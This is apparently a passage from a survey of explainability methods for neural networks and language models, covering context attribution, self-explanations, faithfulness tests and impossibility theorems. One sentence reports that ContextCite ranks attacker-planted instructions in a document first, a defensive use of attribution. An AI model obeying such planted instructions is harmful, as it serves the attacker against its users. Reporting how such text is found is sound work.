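A method may also have to hold constant some choices that the model makes internally. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. As integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the model keeps switching subnetworks, which causes jumps in the output that the gradients don't capture. With 200 steps, the sum of the scores was typically off by 47% from the total it should equal. Keeping the subnetworks fixed reduced the error to 17%.

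### Tracing an answer back to its context

Many chatbots answer from documents supplied with the question, and users want to know which passages an answer came from. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish two versions of this request in *ContextCite*. Corroborative attribution finds passages that support a statement, as a footnoted source would. Contributive attribution finds passages that caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no passage supports the statement, but the misread sentence still caused it.

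ContextCite looks for causes. The user selects a statement in the answer, and the method does the following:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of sentences, and repeat this to make, for example, 32 altered copies.
3. For each copy, compute the probability that the model would write the selected statement, given the question and the part of the answer that comes before it.
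4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability, on a logit scale, from which sentences were present. The fit favors explanations in which most sentences have a weight of 0.

The remaining weights are the importance scores. This is close to LIME, with sentences as features and no extra weight for copies that resemble the original. The model never generates a new answer, so the explained output stays the same.

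Thirty-two copies can be enough because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In one example, the documents contained 98 sentences, and two accounted for nearly all the effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries, using two small language models. They deleted the top-ranked sentences and measured how far the statement's probability fell. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat scores from gradients, attention, text similarity and leave-one-out. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

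ContextCite's scores also had practical uses. When an attacker had planted instructions in a document, the planted text ranked first more than 95% of the time. Llama-3-8B was better at assessing the accuracy of its own answers when given only the top-ranked sentences than when given the full text.

Random deletion also detects repeated information, which leave-one-out misses. ContextCite deletes each sentence about half the time, so if two sentences give the same date, both will be missing from about a quarter of the copies, and both will get some credit.

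But nobody can delete what a model learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a programming manual that correctly describes a command. If the model already learned the command in training, removing the passage hardly changes the answer, so the passage gets a low score.

Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite and three other methods on three language models, before and after training the models further on a set of cybersecurity documents. Each question came with three passages from those documents and three from documents left out of the training. The extra training changed which passages ranked highest. Agreement between the rankings before and after ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. They also adapted the methods to identify which passages the model had been trained on. The best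 result was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Whether the scores should be called unfaithful depends on the question they are meant to answer. If removing a passage doesn't affect the answer, a low score correctly describes the passage's effect. The score is misleading only to someone who takes it to mean that the passage is irrelevant. For example, a developer might discard low-scoring passages and lose the evidence that readers need to check the answer.

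Passages can also substitute for one another. On the largest model before the extra training, the three passages that one method ranked highest provided the full benefit of the context on their own. Removing those three eliminated only 44% of that benefit, because the other passages contained much of the same information.

ContextCite needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the model's prompts and responses. The method trains a separate network to tell matching prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones, then uses it to train a second network that picks the prompt sentences that fit a given sentence of the response. Once trained, the second network doesn't need to query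 the original model.

To test it, they asked models to write short biographies from lists of facts. For each target sentence in a biography, they had the model write again from only the selected facts, and then from only the remaining facts. A separate program judged how strongly each new text implied the target sentence. The table shows the difference between the two, so higher is better:

| How the facts were selected | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
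|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.244 | −0.283 |
| By matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| By asking the model itself | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| By the new method | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| By a version of LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 |

LIME did slightly better than the new method on both models, but it used about 1,000 queries per prompt. The new method used 20,000 queries for training and none afterwards, so it uses fewer in total beyond about 20 prompts. LIME removes sentences from the prompt being explained and records how the model responds. The new method's trained network infers from other prompts which sentences usually matter, so it cannot detect when the model did something unusual on this one.

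### Asking the model

Language models can also answer the question themselves. Rezaee and colleagues report that their method beat the models' own selections in the biography test, but this was true only for Llama, and Gemma's selections were the best in the table. On another measure, based on how probable the original sentence remained, Gemma's selections scored 0.014, against 0.204 for Rezaee and colleagues' method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such tests rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary.

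*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tests whether a model can say which part of a prompt most affects its answer. It removes each part in turn and counts how often the answer changes. One prompt asks how many hours two people need for a 360-piece puzzle if one places four pieces a minute and the other two. The model answers 1. Without the request for hours, it usually answers 60, the number of minutes. Without the numbers, it guesses a small number of hours, and a guess of 1 would count as no change.

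The best recent evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from testing whether they help predict a model's behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), some models predicted the behaviour of others, with and without the explanations those models gave. The explanations raised accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The reasons therefore contain information about how the models decide, but they need not be what produced the answers, because a reason that only tends to accompany the real cause would also improve predictions.

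*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models' edits also overlapped more with the words people had marked as important. These results are hard to interpret because anyone can turn a positive review into a negative one by changing "good" to "bad", without knowing anything about the model that classifies it.

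Other results are less encouraging. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that models' reports about their own state changed with the framing of the situation, even when the state stayed the same. It also cites a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, in which features planted in the prompt biased the models' reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a general reason to doubt such explanations: a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to a record of how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, and the model may then explain a different decision from the one the user asked about.

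These studies suggest that stated reasons are informative on average but unreliable as an account of any single answer. Better models may make them more reliable, but a stated reason would still give a consideration in favour of the answer, whereas a highlight based on deletion describes how the output depends on the input. A few more runs of the model can confirm or refute the highlight.

Suppose a language model labels Review 2 positive and gives the reason that the reviewer called the film very good. That justification is sound even if deleting "very good" leaves the label unchanged because "nice" is still there. The justification is also text the model generated, and it has its own causes. To find out why the model mentioned "very good" rather than "nice", someone would have to delete words from the review again, this time with the stated reason as the output to explain.

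## Tests of whether a highlight is faithful

Running a model a few more times can show that a highlight is unfaithful, but it is less clear what would show that one is faithful. Developers test a classifier by comparing its labels with the correct ones, and there is no list of a network's actual reasons to compare highlights with. Jacovi and Goldberg reject two substitutes. The first is comparing highlights with passages that people marked, which justify the correct label and so don't help when the prediction is wrong. The second is measuring whether people make better decisions with the highlights. Suppose a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, even though no highlight had anything to do with the model's reasons.

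Researchers therefore test for properties they expect a faithful explanation to have. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind these tests and left open whether they are true, but all three have counterexamples.

### Three assumptions

Some tests assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. Under this assumption, the adversarial models that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to match a model's predictions with different attention weights are evidence against attention as a faithful explanation. But the assumption can fail. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes X-ray images from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that stamps the time on its images. If the stamp appeared on exactly the images that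 show cancer, a model that relied on the stamp would give the same labels as one that relied on the tissue.

Removing the stamp would tell those two models apart, but no input would distinguish the sentiment program from the one that looks up all three phrases and returns the highest score.

Other tests assume that similar decisions on similar inputs have similar reasons. Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues, for example, shift every input by the same constant and check whether the explanation changes while the decision stays the same. Bastings and colleagues cite a finding that contradicts this assumption. BERT classifiers trained on film reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". Adding that rating to a long positive review barely changes the input and leaves the label positive, but it changes the reason for the label.

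Tests that remove the highest-scoring words assume that each part of the input contributes independently. "Very" and "good" in Review 2 break this assumption. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model that needs only one of two features breaks it too. If a test removes the two features in turn, removing the first doesn't change the prediction, so that feature wrongly appears useless.

Jacovi and Goldberg object that researchers mostly use such tests to find one failure and declare a method unfaithful. An explanation is simpler than the model, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did, and every method will eventually fail. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some inputs but not others. They leave the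 exact criteria to future work.

Their argument applies to explanations of a model's whole reasoning. A narrower explanation, such as a leave-one-out score, can be exactly right about the one effect it measures.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most common tests for text erase words and run the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, define two measures:

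```
comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
sufficiency       = m(x) − m(r alone)
```

Here r is the highlight, and m is the model's probability for the class it predicted from the full text x. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model loses confidence without the highlighted words, and low sufficiency, meaning that those words alone keep the model about as confident as it was with the full text.

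The same subtractions work for the sentiment program's score of 0.9 for Review 2:

| Highlight | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very, good | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| good, nice | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| very, nice | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| very, good, nice | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

"Very good" is the best pair by sufficiency and the worst by comprehensiveness. Both rankings are correct, because "very good" is the phrase that set the score, but removing both "good" and "nice" is what would bring the score down to 0.

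Highlighting all three words gives the best result on both measures, and so would highlighting the entire review. A fair comparison therefore has to fix the length. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues compare the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. These are the averages for three of their datasets, with comprehensiveness before the slash and sufficiency after it:

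| Source of the scores | Film reviews | Fact checking | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.105 / 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.180 / 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.437 / 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 / 0.330 | 0.034 / 0.122 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME does best throughout, but it has an advantage because it gets its scores from deletions and the test also uses deletions to judge them. Attention does worse than random scores on sufficiency for inference. On film reviews, however, attention agrees with the human rationales better than LIME does, so ranking the two methods by agreement with people would reverse their order.

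Both measures also require running the model on texts with gaps, and these off-distribution inputs can distort the scores. DeYoung and colleagues don't claim to have found the best measures, and they call their public ranking a "results board" because no single measure decides it. According to Sarpong and Commey, evaluations on the same benchmarks have led to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind a set of scores.

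### Keeping the same amount of text

Some newer erasure tests use the importance scores directly instead of picking the top words. Soft-NS, a 2024 test, keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, which is between 0 and 1, and measures how close the model's output stays to the original. A companion test, Soft-NC, removes words with the same probabilities.

In January 2026 Huang and Chan showed that this design favours methods with high average scores, because higher scores keep more of the text. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while four gradient-based methods kept between 18 and 21. Random scores came second of eight methods on Soft-NS, with 0.132, while integrated gradients got 0.089.

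Their correction raises every score s_i to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share π of the m words:

```
(1/m) Σ_i s_i^α = π
```

For example, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 keep 70% of the words on average, and their squares keep 51% without changing how the words rank. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results in one number. With this correction, random scores came last on the same film reviews.

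In the corrected results for short film-review sentences, most methods beat random scores on the keeping test only when they kept between 50% and 65% of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs that much context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. A highlight usually marks far fewer than half the words, so these results give little support to short highlights.

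### Removing pixels and retraining

With images too, a drop in accuracy after removal could come from lost information or from unfamiliar inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these causes with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
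2. Replace a fixed share of the top pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The larger the drop, the better the method.

The original network classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, but networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike those the original network was trained on, not because information was missing.

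The methods did badly. Removing the pixels ranked highest by gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did, on all three datasets and at every level of removal. SmoothGrad did no better. Two related methods did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance.

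However, Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the method explained. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, that is weaker evidence that the pixels were uninformative, because the images may contain the same information elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the original model uses only one feature and the retrained model does equally well with another, ROAR will reject a correct explanation.

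The horse classifier that relied on a source tag would probably be such a case. If someone removed the tags and retrained the classifier, the new network could learn to recognise the horses themselves, and its accuracy might hardly change. The heatmap that exposed the fault would then score poorly on ROAR. *GANMEX* (2020) rightly treats ROAR as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, rather than those of a particular model.

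*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained model can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a method marks the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped gap. Random gaps contain no such cue, which may partly explain why random removal did more damage than removal guided by gradients.

### Scrambling the network

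An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new saliency map with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set, then compared their maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

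Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers had scrambled. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM heatmaps. Such maps can't help anyone debug a network. They look convincing because they resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a trained model. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so those methods passed.

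Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several rounds of scrambling, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores changed, and the correlation between the signed rankings dropped to about zero almost as soon as the scrambling began. These methods therefore pass the test only if the reader uses the signs.

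Two later papers question what it means to fail such a test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures affected the results. In a picture of a handwritten digit on an empty background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a map may correctly highlight it whether the network is trained or random.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which only part of the picture matters. One task joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but mainly the espresso for the trained one, so it passed this version of the test, as did plain gradients. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but conclude that this requirement may be too weak to show which method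 is better.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise scores very well on these checks. A common measure of similarity between two maps includes their covariance, which is about zero for unrelated noise. Noisy methods such as plain gradients therefore get low similarity scores, which count in their favor.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should survive some scrambling of the network. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever happens in the later layers. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged. In one such network, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the originals after the researchers scrambled a single layer. When they tested the methods by covering parts of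 the image instead, guided backpropagation did much better than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which reverses the earlier result.

The scrambling test can still expose a method that ignores the model, but passing it is only weak evidence that a highlight is faithful. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image classifier and finds little similarity between the maps before and after scrambling. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, but noise would have produced the same low similarity.

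### Planting the cause

Researchers can also train a model whose reasons they know. Bastings and colleagues did this to compare gradient scores, planting invented tokens in the training data. They made each of three datasets 20% larger by adding artificial examples with three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In another, a token determines the label only if a second token is also present. In the last, the order of two tokens determines the label, and neither token is informative alone.

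Models trained with the shortcuts classified at least 99.7% of new artificial examples correctly, while models trained only on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so the ordinary words in those examples were no help. The table shows what share of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top, as a range across the datasets and shortcuts:

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
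|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 99% | 87–100% | 37–100% | 50–56% |
| Gradient times input | 29–59% | 31–58% | 100% | 35–92% |
| Integrated gradients | 69–99% | 47–71% | 99–100% | 67–95% |
| LIME | 98–100% | 59–88% | 100% | 66–85% |

A method that finds one token of a pair and misses the other gets 50%, so success with one token doesn't guarantee success with two. The results also depended on the methods' settings. The integrated gradients figures for BERT use a mask token as the baseline, but with a baseline of zeros the method did no better than gradient times input. LIME's figures use 3,000 altered copies of each text. With only 100 copies, it found the single token in 67% of the comments in one dataset, down from 100%.

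It is harder to be sure what caused a prediction if the original features still predict the label. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) built an image benchmark from models whose important features were supposed to be known in advance. Zhou and colleagues object that when both the background and an added object predict the label, a model can rely on the background alone and ignore the object.

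Their own design removes this possibility. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned labels at random, so nothing about the birds could predict the labels. They then altered every image with a positive label by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. A network can only do better than chance on new images by detecting the alteration.

Of 100 networks, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy, and for these, nearly all of the importance should fall inside the altered area. Zhou and colleagues tested gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, and none consistently came close to that result. SHAP did best, but where the alteration covered 40% of the image, it placed only 69% of the importance there on average, compared with 40% for scores spread evenly over the image. Subtle alterations, which a developer would most need help to find, were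 no easier to detect than obvious ones, and SHAP was worse at finding faint watermarks than bold ones.

A similar test used beer reviews with random labels. The researchers changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. An attention-based classifier learned the rule with over 97% accuracy, but the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text. Select-predict models selected the articles almost perfectly in most cases. But when only half of each review followed the rule, those models also selected articles from the other half, which were useless for the prediction.

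Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test an explanation method before using it on a real model, by training a model that must use a known feature and checking that the method finds it.

### Why a planted cause can leave the answer open

Even when we know what a model must have learned, we can't always know the right highlight for a given input. Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A model could recognise a negative image by the watermark at the bottom or by the empty space at the top. A highlight on the empty space could therefore be correct, even though it looks like a mistake. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept importance anywhere that either watermark could appear. This avoids rejecting correct highlights, but the test can't show which of the two cues the model used.

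One response is to control more of the experiment. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses a fully synthetic setting, which is crude compared with real datasets but lets researchers be much more certain about what matters. Even when the model is completely known, though, a prediction can have more than one correct explanation, as Review 2 does. A planted-cause test gives a clear result only when its designers have made the question simple enough, for example by letting a single token decide the label. It can also show that a method is wrong when the method highlights something the model can't have used.

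### Comparing scores with interventions

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared importance scores with the effects of changing a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits this activity into separate features, to obtain 32,768 features from GPT-2. They trained small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features, and scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. They then increased the activity of 116 features, one at a time, and measured how much each increase changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

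For the more complex of the two classifiers, the three methods' rankings correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with one another but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is faithful. But the correlations with the effects may also be low because the scores explain the small classifier's output, while the interventions measure GPT-2's choice of the next word. A feature could matter to one and not the other.

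Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added an opinionated clause to a neutral sentence, the scores ranked a feature whose activity had changed above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, this fell to 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues had found the same weakness in images, where saliency maps often detected a watermark better than its absence.

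## Why methods disagree, and what has been proved about their limits

No test of faithfulness has shown one method to be clearly best, so people often run several methods on the same prediction and compare the results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

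### How much the methods disagree

Almost all the interviewees accepted that the scores would differ, since methods such as LIME and SHAP calculate them differently. They objected when two explanations had different top features, ranked the top features in a different order or gave the same feature opposite signs. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

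Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. For Review 2, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the top two words are "very" and "good" by leave-one-out but "good" and "nice" by Shapley values, so feature agreement is 0.5. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both rankings.

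They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on several models. These are some of the results for text and images, where 1 means full agreement:

| Data | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| News sentences | Top 11 words in the same positions, most pairs of methods | below 0.1 |
| News sentences | Top 11 words shared by gradients and gradient times input | 0.61 |
| Photographs | Ranking of regions by LIME and Kernel SHAP | 0.90 |
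| Photographs | Ranking of pixels by integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | 0.001 |

The last two rows differ partly because LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked a few large regions in each photograph, while the gradient methods ranked every pixel. Most single pixels probably have so little effect on the prediction that their order is close to arbitrary.

The methods also disagreed about a network that used only seven input features to predict whether the COMPAS program would rate a defendant as high-risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants. Gradients and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, but the first pair consistently disagreed with the second.

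*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2021) compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP on film reviews and sentence pairs. Average agreement, measured by Kendall's τ (where 1 means identical rankings), was 0.43 for a BiLSTM but only 0.11 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

Average τ values can exaggerate the conflict, because τ gives the order of filler words as much weight as the order of the important ones. A follow-up paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), shows a sentence whose average τ was 0.01 even though the heatmaps looked alike and nearly all highlighted "technically". But filler words can't explain the low agreement on the top 11 words of news sentences.

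Jain and Wallace used low agreement with other methods as evidence against attention as an explanation. Neely and colleagues reject that test because, on DistilBERT, it would count against every method they tried. They doubt that one ideal ranking exists, since a ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour and several may be equally faithful.

### How people settle a disagreement

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which one they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. About another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

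None of these reasons shows which explanation is faithful to the model. Intuition is an especially poor guide, because people who rely on it choose the explanation that seems plausible. They would have rejected the heatmap that showed the horse classifier used a source tag.

Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

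Neely and colleagues suggest trying several methods and having people check the results against their intuition about the task, which again rewards plausibility. *Order in the Court* had earlier recommended diagnostic tests, which is better advice. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This might spare users some confusion, but agreement doesn't make the explanations faithful.

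### Straight lines over different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight common methods do versions of the same thing. Each one fits a linear model to the classifier over some neighbourhood, a set of altered copies of the input:

```
g* = argmin over g of  E_ξ [ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]
```

Here f is the classifier, x₀ is the input, ξ is a random alteration and g is a linear model. The error ℓ compares either the outputs of f and g or their slopes. The methods differ only in these choices:

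| Method | Neighbourhood | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Inputs extremely close to the original | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The original with random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | The original with random noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | The original, scaled down very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | The original, scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
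| Occlusion | One feature altered at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | Random features removed, with more weight on close copies | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Random features removed, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

The fits disagree because they cover different ranges. For the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the best line in the immediate neighbourhood of x = 2 has a slope of 0, while the best line over the whole range from 0 to 2 has a slope of 0.5. Each is right for its own range. The table also fits the pattern in the seven-feature network, where gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients. Both methods in the first pair alter the input by adding noise, and both in the second by scaling it.

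Han and colleagues then prove, in a "no free lunch" theorem, that no explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood unless the classifier is itself linear. The reason is that if even the best linear model is wrong by some amount d for at least one input, then every linear model is wrong by at least d somewhere, and a neighbourhood that includes that input will reveal the error. The theorem doesn't show where that neighbourhood is, and if it is far from any input the user cares about, the failure may not matter.

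As a guide to choosing a method, they propose a minimum requirement: if the classifier is linear, the explanation should recover it exactly.

Their account doesn't cover Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT or guided backpropagation. Sarpong and Commey give a broader list of five choices: what a missing feature means, what reference the input is compared with, which path connects the two, which altered copies of the input count as local, and what quantity a method passes backwards through the network.

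Some disagreement, however, is error. Neely and colleagues tested two SHAP approximations, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which are both supposed to estimate Shapley values. On DistilBERT, the average τ between them ranged from 0.04 to 0.18 across datasets. If both had estimated the same values accurately, their rankings would have been much closer.

### Why a score may not predict the effect of a change

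A positive score for income from SHAP or integrated gradients can't guarantee that earning slightly more would help a loan applicant. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

One feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare three models:

| t | 0 (baseline) | 0.75 | 1 (input) | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
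| f(t) | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.1 |
| g(t) | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| h(t) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.1 |

The model f returns t. The model g rises with slope 2 until t = 0.75, then falls with slope −2. Both gain 1 between the baseline (t = 0) and the input (t = 1), so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. But increasing t slightly from 1 raises the output of f and lowers the output of g. The model h falls at first, then matches f from t = 0.75 onwards. Its output is the same at the baseline and the input, so the feature's score is 0, even though h responds to a small change at the input exactly as f does.

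These scores correctly account for the difference from the baseline, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions of what a change to the input would do. The gradient, which is 1 for f and h and −2 for g, does predict the effect of a small enough change.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. This lets Bilodeau and colleagues extend the construction to models with many features. Suppose a user looks only at the scores and decides whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Then:

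```
guaranteed success rate when the output rises
  + guaranteed success rate when the output falls  ≤  1
```

The guaranteed rate is the lowest success rate across all models that behave in that way. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which equals the limit. No rule for interpreting the scores can exceed this limit, because models such as f and g produce the same scores but require opposite answers.

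The theorem mainly assumes two things. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the input, with at least part of the baseline outside the range of interest. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces, like g, as the class of ordinary neural networks is. If the user knows that the model is linear, the problem does not arise, because a single line through the baseline and the input fixes the slope everywhere.

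A similar failure occurs with words that are either present or absent, even though they don't meet the first assumption. The four-line program and the model that adds 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" have the same Shapley values for Review 1, but deleting "good" lowers only the adding model's output.

Importance scores can usually be helpful even if they have no worst-case guarantee, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. For each feature, they ran the network on copies of the input that differed only in that feature, by up to 10% of its range. This showed whether raising the feature increased the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They then tried to predict both results from the importance scores.

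SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, as one might expect, because the questions were about small changes. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing. That result is less worrying because the features were single pixels, and people who look at a heatmap usually care about whole regions.

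A Shapley value close to zero doesn't by itself show that a feature has no effect, because the feature's effects in different combinations can cancel out. A 2021 study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the overall hazard ratio, a measure of how long patients survive.

### Asking the model directly

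Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. For the models f and g, evaluating each at 1.1 is enough to show whether raising the input by 0.1 would help.

Checking that a feature has no effect anywhere in a range takes more runs. Their method tries n random values and reports an effect if any of them changes the output by more than a chosen amount ε. It never reports an effect that isn't there, and if the feature does have an effect of the relevant size, the chance of finding it is at least:

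```
1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ
```

Here δ is the width of the range and L is a limit on how steeply the output can change. With L = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.05, 22 runs give a 90% chance. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and the paper's estimate for ten pixels in which a watermark might appear is about 20,000. The method also needs a reliable value for L, because without a limit on steepness the output could have a narrow spike between any two tested values.

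Knowing something about the model can also make ordinary explanations useful. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) measures an explanation by how much it adds to what the user already knows about the model. Common explanations add nothing under weak assumptions, but become informative if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust. The paper conjectures that useful local explanations for every input are possible only if the model is already simple.

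### Correlated features and retraining

The results so far concern one trained model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit, on global rankings of features across models that someone has retrained from different random starting points. They consider three properties:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the trained model gives it more importance.
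- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order. This is unrelated to the completeness axiom for importance scores.

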